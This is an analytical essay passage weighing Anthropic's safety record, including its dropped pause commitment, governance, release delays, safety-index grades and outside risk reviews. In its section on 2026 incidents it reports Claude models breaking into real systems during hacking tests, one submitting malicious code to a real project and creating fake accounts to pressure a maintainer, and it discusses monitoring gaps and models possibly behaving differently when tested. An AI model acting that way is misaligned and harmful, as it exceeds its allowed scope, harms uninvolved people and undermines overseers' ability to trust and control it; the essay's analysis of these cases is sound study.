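*Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) argues that similar frameworks could be parallel responses to the same regulatory pressure, and proposes checking whether safety practices spread faster than capabilities. Dubach thought the evidence up to May 2026 leaned towards capabilities spreading faster. The comparison is a reasonable test of whether the industry is becoming safer, but it can't identify the cause. Safety practices could spread quickly because of regulators, or slowly despite Anthropic's strong influence.

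Internal drafts and emails might show whether OpenAI based its framework on the RSP, wrote it in response to a government request, or both. Researchers could use rivals' hiring records to test Amodei's story about recruits, in which he doesn't name the practices or the companies. If candidates changed rivals' behaviour, the practices they mentioned should have improved soon afterwards, while similar practices that nobody mentioned stayed the same.

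Outsiders can look for unusual details that rivals share with Anthropic and that no regulator asked for, since these suggest copying. They can also watch whether rivals follow when Anthropic does something burdensome that the law doesn't yet require. Its decision to admit outside evaluators was a promising test because it had a clear date and was hard to mistake for ordinary business practice. The White House accord has made the result harder to interpret, since a rival that now admits evaluators may be following the government rather than Anthropic.

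### The objection from repetition

Anthropic is one of several companies whose founders said they were worried about safety. DeepMind's founders were already discussing the dangers of advanced AI when they started the company in 2010. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly because they didn't want Google, which had bought DeepMind, to control the technology. Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI because they distrusted its leaders. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left and started Safe Superintelligence, whose only intended product is a safe superintelligence. Each of these companies became another competitor for researchers and computing power.

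*It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, an April Fools' post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes fun of the pattern of researchers leaving AI companies to found safer ones. It urges worried employees to found a still safer company and proposes OpenAI's structure as if it were new, with a nonprofit board that can dismiss the chief executive and a large technology company that supplies the computing power.

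Critics can take the pattern seriously without doubting the founders' sincerity. Each group thought the existing leaders were careless and trusted itself to do better. It then needed money and powerful models to have any influence, and its success gave the next group a reason to start a company. Each decision can look sensible by itself, but together they produce a crowded race. Amodei has called the years since he left OpenAI "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of building AI, though unlike the two sides of a proper experiment, these companies push each other to move faster.

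Anthropic's defenders can reply that in 2020, when OpenAI and DeepMind already existed, the founders could only stay under leaders they distrusted, abandon frontier research or start their own company. Other developers were also entering the field, and by March 2022 Amodei could list large language models at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google, and others in China, South Korea and Israel. Gan's model suggests that an extra competitor does less harm in a crowded field. Four companies with overlapping staff are also a small sample, so OpenAI's failure to satisfy its safety-minded employees doesn't prove that Anthropic will fail in the same way. Anthropic did at least write the highest-scoring of the 12 frameworks.

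This argument is a good defence of people who had few options, but it would equally justify a fifth company whose founders distrusted Anthropic. To avoid that, founders have to explain why the pressures that changed their former employer won't change them. Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence have given nearly opposite answers. Anthropic believes that commercial success gives it influence over the industry, while Safe Superintelligence set out to avoid commercial pressure by selling nothing until it has built a safe superintelligence.

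According to Dubach, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it offered Amodei the job of chief executive or a merger with Anthropic, and he declined both. Dubach takes this as strong evidence that Amodei cared more about safety than status. Someone who objects to founding more and more AI companies could see it as a missed chance to combine two frontier developers under the more cautious leader. But OpenAI soon reinstated Altman, so the merger might have collapsed anyway.

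## Anthropic's early assurances and later conduct

People who back Anthropic because it is careful are mostly betting on its future conduct. Caution is easy while models are weak and rivals are far behind, but it will matter most when models are powerful and rivals are close. The best evidence of how the company will act then is how it acted when its earlier assurances became hard to keep. It gave up two of them, an informal understanding that it would not push the capability frontier and a written policy of pausing if its safeguards fell behind. It has also held models back several times without being forced to.

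### What Amodei told investors and others

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, wrote online that he believed the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier. The comment later disappeared, but it prompted the writer Gwern to describe a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Gwern had understood that Anthropic would invest heavily in scaling and build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would sell access only to second-best ones. Gwern had also understood that it would wait for another company to release something better and then catch up.

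The plan Gwern described restricts what Anthropic releases but not what it trains, so a company could follow it fully while keeping the most capable model in the world unreleased. Nolan's heading for an account of Anthropic's founding, "A close second", describes a similar position in the market.

A critic of the company later reported that Nishad Singh, a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and another early investor, had the same impression as Moskovitz. The critic also said that Anthropic's leaders had told prospective employees and philanthropic funders the same thing. No one else seems to have confirmed the report about Singh. Hubinger looked into Anthropic's strategy before joining and never got the impression that it would refuse to advance the state of the art. Hubinger remembered a vaguer policy of thinking carefully about releases and improving capabilities for the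 sake of safety research.

The public statements are weaker than the private ones. Besides his 2022 remark about not racing ahead, Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel in a 2023 interview that Anthropic had not caused the recent acceleration but, once it happened, "did a lot of things to stay on the frontier". *Core views*, the closest thing to a written policy, said Anthropic had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, which implies that the company had been reluctant to release a model far ahead of them. But it also warned that too much caution could leave safety researchers working on outdated systems. Even one of the harshest critics of Anthropic's later conduct knew of no public statement that the company would stay behind the frontier.

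Anthropic gave investors a different emphasis, predicting in a leaked pitch deck that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Defenders have tried to reconcile this with the second-best plan by suggesting that Anthropic might have meant to stay ahead of new entrants while keeping level with OpenAI, or to train the best models without selling them. Both readings are possible, but a company asking for a billion dollars or more would not normally expect investors to assume it planned to hold back its best product.

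### From Claude 3 to the lead

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, advertised its largest version as better than rivals' models, and said frequent updates would follow. Critics thought the announcement was misleading whether or not the claim was true, because Anthropic had either pushed the frontier after leading people to believe it wouldn't or advertised its model inaccurately.

The release departed less from Anthropic's earlier assurances than the advertising suggested. One defender noted that on most tests the model was not much better than the year-old GPT-4, and that it did worse than a version of GPT-4 from the previous November. OpenAI was presumably preparing a stronger model. A company that wanted to remain a close second could have released the same model, though it would probably have described it more modestly.

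No such defence applies to 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, had set a record on an index that combines many benchmarks. OpenAI roughly tied it within days. Amodei, who once presented the lead as something to avoid, now defends it as a way to influence other companies.

### Promise, intention or impression

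Unlike a statement of intention, which can lapse when circumstances change, a promise is something the speaker can be held to. Moskovitz believed he had heard a commitment. If Amodei told him that Anthropic would never release the best model, and knew that he was investing partly for that reason, that was a promise even if nothing was written down. But nobody has published a record of what was said, and the listeners did not all hear the same thing. Several employees later told a critic that there had never been an explicit commitment, only a general priority at the time.

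The evidence supports fairly well the view that Anthropic's early assurances were a statement of intention. Amodei's remarks in 2022, Gwern's account and the delay of the first Claude all fit a real plan to avoid leading the market. ChatGPT then started the race that the plan was supposed to prevent, which weakened the reasons for the plan. A company can change its strategy in that situation without having lied about the old one.

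When the plan changed, Anthropic does not seem to have told the people relying on it. The company published the RSP in September 2023, and its staff later pointed to it as the real limit on how fast Anthropic would go. The RSP allowed Anthropic to advance the frontier if its safeguards kept up, but did not mention that this replaced an earlier understanding. Many people who cared about safety still thought the company was trying not to lead, which probably helped it recruit them.

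At least some employees knew about the misunderstanding. When a critic raised Moskovitz's belief with a group of them, they agreed it was odd and the conversation moved on. Anthropic therefore probably left a false impression uncorrected, at least for a time. There is much less evidence that Amodei set out to create it. Hubinger's public comments after the Claude 3 release corrected it for anyone following the argument, so people who joined later had less reason to be surprised.

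### The promise to pause

The RSP's pause commitment was far more definite. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous they might be and set out the safeguards each level required. When Anthropic introduced the policy in 2023, the company wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes this line. According to Williams and Freund, the commitment covered deployment as well as development.

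Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was public, written and specific enough for an outsider to say what would violate it, but Anthropic had written it for itself and could rewrite it. In 2025 a critic complained that the company had already dropped several parts without clearly saying so, including a commitment to define each safety level before training models at the level below. The RSP did affect Anthropic's conduct, though. In May 2025, after its tests suggested that Claude Opus 4 might help novices make biological weapons, the company released the model under the stricter protections that the policy called for.

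Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the requirement to pause. Anthropic replaced it with recommendations for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", and risk reports with provisions for outside review. An appendix covers commitments that relate to competitors. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the old policy required training to stop at a threshold unless the company could be certain of safety. A board member defended the new flexibility as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", though Ulysses did this because he knew that he would later want to steer towards the Sirens.

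Anthropic's main reason for narrowing its safety pledge was that pausing alone might make the world less safe. In a post quoted by Shapero (2026) in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, it argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, told TIME, in a remark reprinted by Futurism, that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He also saw little sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". In a statement reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

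Kaplan's first claim goes too far, because whether a lone pause helps is an open question and Kaplan spoke as if the answer were obvious. In Gan's model, a lab that nearly stops its capability research lowers the risk considerably, even though its rivals respond only a little. However, Gan's inputs are assumptions, and a lab that stopped would lose its influence as well as ending its own contribution to the danger.

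The second reason does not seem new. Anthropic already had strong competitors in 2023, and the first RSP made no exception for ordinary commercial rivalry. If the promise to pause depended on the company's hope that the industry would come to agree about the risks, people who trusted it deserved to know.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. He also asks why any other developer should make such a promise if Anthropic couldn't. Anthropic did announce the change and give its reasons, and it is unclear whether the old policy would have required a pause at that point. However, the promise would only have mattered once keeping it hurt the company, so withdrawing it before then protects the public no more than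 breaking it secretly would have, though it is more honest.

Anthropic has also revised the new text. It lists three further versions by 26 May, so the policy changed four times in about three months. Some of those changes may be minor or improvements, but an employee who joins because of a particular clause has no assurance that it will still be in the policy at the end of the year.

### Who can hold the company to its word

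Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. It also set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust elects and can remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering in November. On paper, this is a stronger check than most companies have.

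The prospectus also disclosed a check on the trust. The seven co-founders hold, through their own company, a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Selling more ordinary shares does not dilute this majority (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The trust has no authority over strategy or daily management, so it can influence how a model is trained only through the directors it chooses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz thinks the trust would govern the company once enough founders had left, but sees it as a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

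Its appointments partly support that view. The directors it has chosen include Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. A critic could find little sign that Hastings had taken an interest in catastrophic risk from AI. Narasimhan at least comes from an industry where companies have to prove their products are safe before selling them.

Founder control has a clear advantage for people who want caution, because outside shareholders can't vote to make the company go faster, but investors can apply pressure in other ways. When Anthropic was seeking money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, Amodei wrote that the hope of future investment could give investors "some soft power", and that the company should hold firm if they asked for more. Spending commitments may matter more than shareholders. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing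 power at roughly $800 billion and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal almost twelve years of revenue. The company had about $131 billion in hand before the offering, so a short delay would not endanger it, but a long halt in growth might.

Former employees are another possible check, but Anthropic once limited what some of them could say. Its severance agreements barred departing staff from disparaging the company and, in some cases, from revealing that they had agreed to this. The company dropped these clauses only after a public outcry over similar ones at OpenAI. A co-founder said that some agreements had been unclear. A critic disputes this, citing former staff who said that the terms were explicit and that the company had rejected at least one request to change them. Anthropic later promised to let staff raise safety concerns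 in public, which is a real improvement, although it did so only after its earlier restrictions had been exposed.

### Restraint that cost something

Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions. Its refusal to drop limits on military use, which led to a dispute with the Pentagon, was expensive but had little to do with slowing AI down. The delays to its own models are more directly relevant to that.

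The first of these, the six-month delay to Claude in 2022, may have been the largest commercial sacrifice. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei said the technology was so new that the company was unsure of its safety properties. ChatGPT then made OpenAI the company most people associated with AI. Anthropic might have had that position, though nobody can know whether an earlier Claude would have been as popular. Anthropic also couldn't have known in 2022 how much it was giving up, but it did act on its stated intention when few people were watching.

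In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at hacking, giving it only to selected organisations so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, so the danger was not just marketing. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The restriction delayed general sales by about two months. It gave defenders a head start but did not require Anthropic to stop using the model internally or building the next one.

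News reports disagreed about what Anthropic delayed on 30 November 2026. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a six-week delay to the public release of Anthropic's latest model. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause in general releases. Despite its headline, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) said that the company had pushed back training. Amodei's essay described several separate measures, and the six weeks applied to only one.

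| What Anthropic delayed | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better security for the model's weights, and better alignment |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve | The filters were not good enough for more capable models |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | While testing continued | Stronger monitoring and controls |
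| Use of each new frontier-advancing model in capabilities research | 14 days, as an experiment | A first step towards a limit on RSI |

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that no safety or security incident caused the delay in pretraining. Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It was also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved.

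Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If any lead is less than a month, as CA23 expects, falling six weeks behind could drop Anthropic from first place. But delaying one training run by six weeks does not put a company six weeks behind, because its researchers keep working on better methods. Lifland estimates that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, and thinks this is a slight underestimate.

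The 14-day wait attracted less attention but could have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept the wait in place while AI was taking over research, Lifland's model suggests that AI research would be fully automated about two weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of the minimum he recommends for everyone. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that Amodei presented the 14-day wait as a small first step.

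Investors did not treat this as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened, according to Nolan. Investors may have been responding to other news, such as rumours that the company had found ways to defeat encryption, or they may have thought a reputation for safety mattered more than a six-week pause. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that faking a pause after such a public statement would be reckless, because someone would expose it. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic could settle the question if they can see its training schedule and are free to publish what they find.

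The delay counts in Anthropic's favour in one respect. Mowshowitz read the October prospectus as saying that the company would not pace development alone, apart from admitting evaluators. A month later, it postponed a training run without waiting for anyone else. This is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's argument in February that unilateral restraint made little sense, and it suggests that the company will accept modest sacrifices even after abandoning the rule that might have required them.

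### Relying on future caution

Anthropic has tended to be cautious when a delay was short and it could decide when to resume. It gave up the two assurances that would have constrained it for longer, both because of competition. It dropped the first after ChatGPT had changed the market and the second when rivals were "blazing ahead". This could happen again even if Anthropic acts in good faith, because anyone who believes that a careful developer should lead can use that belief to justify dropping any promise that would make it lose the lead.

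This is a problem for the lesser-evil argument. Many of Anthropic's supporters hope that it will race for now and stop when the danger becomes too great. But the danger is likely to be greatest when AI is speeding up research and a few weeks could decide the race. That is also when a company that believes its rivals are less careful will have its strongest reason to continue.

Amodei has given a new assurance of this kind. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He may well mean it, but he does not say what evidence would change the company's view. In July 2025 he said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that developers would be unable to control the technology. *Core views* had said Anthropic should act as though alignment might be very hard until it had good evidence otherwise. Critics have asked how the company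 would recognise that situation and what it would then do, and have found no clear answer.

The assurance would be more credible if Anthropic named the test results that would stop a training run and let someone outside the company decide whether a model had produced them. Embedded evaluators can report what they see but cannot halt anything. Although the trust can replace most of the directors, the founders and employees may be able to overrule it. In practice, a decision to stop would depend largely on seven founders, who have become extremely rich by continuing to develop AI.

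Supporting Anthropic can still be rational. On the figures in the earlier comparison, someone who thinks alignment is only moderately difficult can disregard all the company's promises and still support it for the care it has already shown. An alignment pessimist has much less room for error, and one who supports Anthropic because they expect it to stop in time is relying on the kind of promise it has been least willing to keep.

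## Judging developers against each other or against a fixed standard

Someone who has stopped relying on Anthropic's promises can still judge the company by how it behaves now, but they need a standard. A developer meets a relative standard if it is safer than its rivals, and an absolute standard only if it is safe enough to go ahead at all, whatever its rivals are doing.

Suppose one developer has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster and its main rival has a 30 percent chance, as in the moderate case of the earlier comparison, and the public is unwilling to accept more than 1 percent. The first developer is the better of the two, but its risk is still fifteen times the limit. If the rival became more reckless and its risk rose to 60 percent, the first developer would compare more favorably, but no one would be safer. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company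 can be both "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

### Fixed limits in aviation and nuclear power

American and European regulators require that any system failure that would destroy an airliner be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as about one in a billion per hour of flight. A manufacturer can't meet this requirement by showing that a competitor's aircraft crash more often. Regulators derived the figure from the accident record, in which airliners had a serious accident about once every million flight hours and system failures caused roughly a tenth of these. They therefore allowed one such accident per ten million hours, assumed that a design might have a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, and divided the allowance among them.

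One of the safety goals the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set in 1986 is that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident. The goal compares a plant's risk with the other dangers people face, not with the risk from other operators' plants.

Frontier AI has no such limit, but limits on other industrial activities give a sense of scale. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as the highest risk an industrial activity may impose on a member of the public. If AI killed everyone, each person's risk would equal the chance of extinction, so the same limit would allow about a 0.1 percent chance of extinction per decade. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent is at least a hundred times higher. His estimate covers all AI, but Anthropic's own share would meet the limit only if it were less than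 a hundredth of the total risk. The limit is also arguably too lax for a risk that everyone shares. With 8 billion people, a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of extinction means 800,000 expected deaths a year, not counting the loss of people who would have been born later.

Measuring the risk is harder than choosing a limit. Aircraft engineers can test how often parts fail, combine the results into an estimate, and check it against decades of accidents. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only show that the model learned in training to do well on the tests. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, also thinks that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove.

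A workable limit for AI would therefore probably require specific evidence rather than set a probability. For example, before training a more capable model, a developer might need outside evaluators to confirm that the current one could not evade its controls even if it tried. The evaluators would need the power to withhold approval, and the developer could not be allowed to change the test afterwards.

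### The grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies in July. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, assessed the companies on 37 indicators in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. The experts were supposed to judge each company against absolute standards, but each could decide how to weight the indicators.

| Company | Grade in winter 2025 | Grade in summer 2026 | Score out of 4.3 | Existential safety, summer 2026 |
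|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

Anthropic came first overall and led in five of the six areas. Its advantage was clearest in governance, where it got a B and OpenAI got a C, and it also did well on sharing information. But it got a D+, the same as OpenAI, on existential safety, which covers preparation for the kind of disaster this dispute is about. The reviewers called the industry's efforts there "entirely inadequate". Existential safety accounts for only four of the 37 indicators, so a company can do quite well overall while doing badly on it.

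Anthropic pulled ahead of OpenAI between the two editions, but its own grade did not improve. This gave a customer choosing between them more reason to pick Anthropic in July than in December, but gave a regulator no more reason to judge Anthropic safe enough.

The grades depend mostly on what companies publish, and only five of the nine answered the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A secretive company might therefore be safer than its grade suggests, though outsiders have no reason to assume so. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* warns that the scores do not certify how safely a company's models behave. Some of the reviewers are also campaigners, and a more lenient panel might have given everyone higher grades, which would affect the absolute verdict more than the ranking. The institute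 stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before companies disclosed the summer's security incidents.

### A low risk that depends on weak models

METR's reviews come closer to an absolute assessment because they assess how dangerous Anthropic's models are without comparing them with another company's. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February, though it thought the evidence might still support the February rating.

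Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low. But they attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report far too weak to confidently rule out misalignment and were not sure that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

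METR's review was fairly light and covered a single document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, so METR had less freedom than an aviation regulator, although Anthropic removed nothing and METR didn't change its conclusions. METR's agreement that the risk was low was a best guess.

Anthropic's own argument also starts with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, the first of eight claims behind its rating. In the report, the company is less confident about its precautions, considering it only "somewhat likely" that they would prevent a catastrophe if a model were severely misaligned and nobody had noticed. It also warns that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

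A low risk rating that depends on limited capabilities has to be reassessed with each generation of models. A month after the October review, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that models were quickly getting better at the skills needed for AI research, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure. Such a rating is also weak evidence of how careful a company is. Mistral's models are less capable than Anthropic's, so they probably pose less risk of this kind today, even though Mistral came last in the index.

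METR found a similar weakness in Anthropic's case about automated research. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but did not think Anthropic had shown this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, but its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do such research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, judged that the risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but added that those models might already have passed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

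Other researchers can't fully check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying that it might help other developers speed up. That is a sensible reason for a company worried about a race, but the removal means the public has to trust the evaluators. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that other scientists can tell a thorough investigation from a friendly one.

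### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, models from at least four leading developers entered real computer systems during tests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in August it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had also confirmed that their models entered other companies' systems.

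Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude broke into real systems during hacking exercises. An outside firm had built the exercises, which were supposed to run without internet access, and the instructions told Claude it was in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in August, in a set the first search had missed. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

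In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and deliberately allowed it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. In both sets of tests, the testers had turned off the safeguards against hacking that customers' versions have.

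Anthropic's explanations were inconsistent. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Mowshowitz, quotes a critic's complaint that the company wrote to Congress blaming the misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, and later backed away from the letter. Amodei conceded the company could have handled this better. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic accepted that poor security was only part of the explanation and also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task, both of which it had seen in earlier models.

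These incidents are poor evidence about which developer is safest. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and published what it found, and a company that searched less would have found less. Counting incidents would penalise the companies that look hardest. A fair comparison would put each developer's model through the same exercise under the same conditions. No one has published a figure for rival models comparable to the British result of nine runs in 43.

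Judging the developers against a fixed standard is easier than comparing them with each other. A reasonable minimum standard is that a model shouldn't break into strangers' computers during a test, and all four companies failed to meet it. But Nordqvist (2026), in *AI safety warnings put the pace of development under scrutiny*, rightly notes that Anthropic's cases exposed failures in a particular testing setup and do not show that an AI system escaped all human control.

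A clean result in all 43 runs would also have left open the possibility that the model behaves badly about 7 percent of the time, because a model with that rate has roughly a 5 percent chance of getting through 43 runs without an incident. Testers would need about 3,000 clean runs to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 1 in 1,000, and about 3 billion for aviation's standard of one in a billion. Even then, they would have to assume that the model does not behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

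### Putting a number on the difference

In an online forum discussion, a critic who thinks Anthropic makes matters worse overall guessed that if an average AI company has an effect of −100 on the future for each dollar it spends, Anthropic's effect is −75. In the critic's view, Anthropic adds to the competition, but a superintelligence under its control would be a little less likely to kill everyone. The critic also guessed that most AI companies care 10 percent as much about safety as they should and that Anthropic cares 15 percent as much, which would put it ahead of its rivals but still far short of the standard.

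The units are arbitrary, and the figures assume that harm is proportional to spending. By this measure, Anthropic would do as much total damage as an average company if it spent a third more. The estimate doesn't depend on company size, since the person who asked for it suggested imagining all the companies at the same size.

If these numbers are taken at face value, the effect of Anthropic's growth depends on where the money comes from. A dollar that moves from an average company to Anthropic reduces harm by 25, while a dollar that would not otherwise have gone to AI adds 75. Anthropic's growth therefore reduces harm overall only if more than 75 percent of its extra money would otherwise have gone to an average rival. Someone could accept that Anthropic is a quarter less harmful than its competitors and still advise a business that has never used AI not to become its customer.

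The critic called −75 a median guess, but also saw a significant chance, though below 50 percent, that Anthropic is the worst company of all, because its reputation might create a false sense of security and block good regulation. That possibility could matter more than the median. Suppose, for illustration, that the true figure has a 70 percent chance of being −75 and a 30 percent chance of being −200. The median is still −75, but the average is −112.5, which is worse than the figure for an ordinary company.

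Another participant thought that Anthropic was doing more damage than OpenAI because it was the most effective at getting people who fear AI to accept the financial incentives of building it. This participant's estimates ranged over orders of magnitude, but all were negative. When informed people disagree this much, the −75 figure is useful for summarizing one person's opinion and seeing which assumptions matter, but not for deciding whether to back the company.

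### Which standard to use

A relative standard is right for choosing among options that will exist anyway. A hospital that has decided to use a frontier model this year has to buy it from someone, and learning that every developer falls short of a fixed standard doesn't help it choose. An absolute standard is right for deciding whether to permit or vouch for something. A fire inspector who finds three nightclubs dangerous shouldn't license any of them, even the least dangerous.

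The Future of Life Institute ranked Anthropic first in July and later published a condemnation of the company for racing towards recursive self-improvement. These judgments can be compatible, because a developer can do better than its competitors and still fall short of a fixed standard.

Many real decisions combine the two questions. An engineer who joins Anthropic is choosing among existing employers but also makes one of them stronger, so the options don't stay fixed. A government that can enforce a strict limit on only some developers has a related problem, because it might stop the one with a 15 percent risk while the one with a 30 percent risk continues. That is a good reason to apply the limit to every developer and to seek a treaty for those abroad. If the government can't do either, it has to compare the developers it would stop with those that would continue.

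An assessment of Anthropic should separate the question of whether the world is better off with the company in it from the question of whether its monitoring works. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report contains a section on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier company. Those benefits may be real, but they are relevant only to the first question.

Anthropic's supporters sometimes confuse the two standards by treating its lead over weak rivals as evidence that it is safe. Beating xAI is not much of an achievement, because the index's reviewers found no sign of a meaningful safety team there. If alignment is very hard, even a lead over good rivals may mean little, since the risk could be 90 percent with Anthropic and 95 percent with a rival.

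Some critics make the other mistake of treating all developers as equivalent because none is good enough. In the moderate case, the difference between a 30 percent and a 15 percent chance of killing everyone amounts to 1.2 billion expected deaths. Someone who supports a ban to save lives can't consistently ignore that difference if the ban fails. Condemning all developers equally also takes away a developer's reason to improve.

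### Whether praise lowers the standard

People who repeatedly hear that a company is the safest may start to define safety by its practices. If that company then relaxes its rules, the public may also lower its standard for acceptable conduct.

Some companies' policies let them weaken their safeguards if a rival does, which turns an absolute standard into a relative one. Developers with such policies could all become less careful and still keep their places in the ranking. In its index, the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and its reviewers complain of shifting standards. The institute asks Anthropic to restore its pause commitment and to replace descriptions of danger with measurable thresholds.

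It is less clear whether this affects the public, because nobody seems to have measured it. The news coverage of the index is mildly reassuring. Axios' headline was about companies retreating from their pledges, and eWeek's was that no major developer had scored above C+. Kulp's (2025) article on the previous edition, *It's 'kind of jarring'*, had a headline about companies with some of the worst grades possible. None of the three led with Anthropic's first place. Rankings may do less harm to public standards when they come with grades that show how low the winner scored.

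But the grades can also mislead. The institute says three companies received failing grades, which suggests that the other six passed. Three of those six, Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, got an F for existential safety.

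## Support for binding regulation as a test

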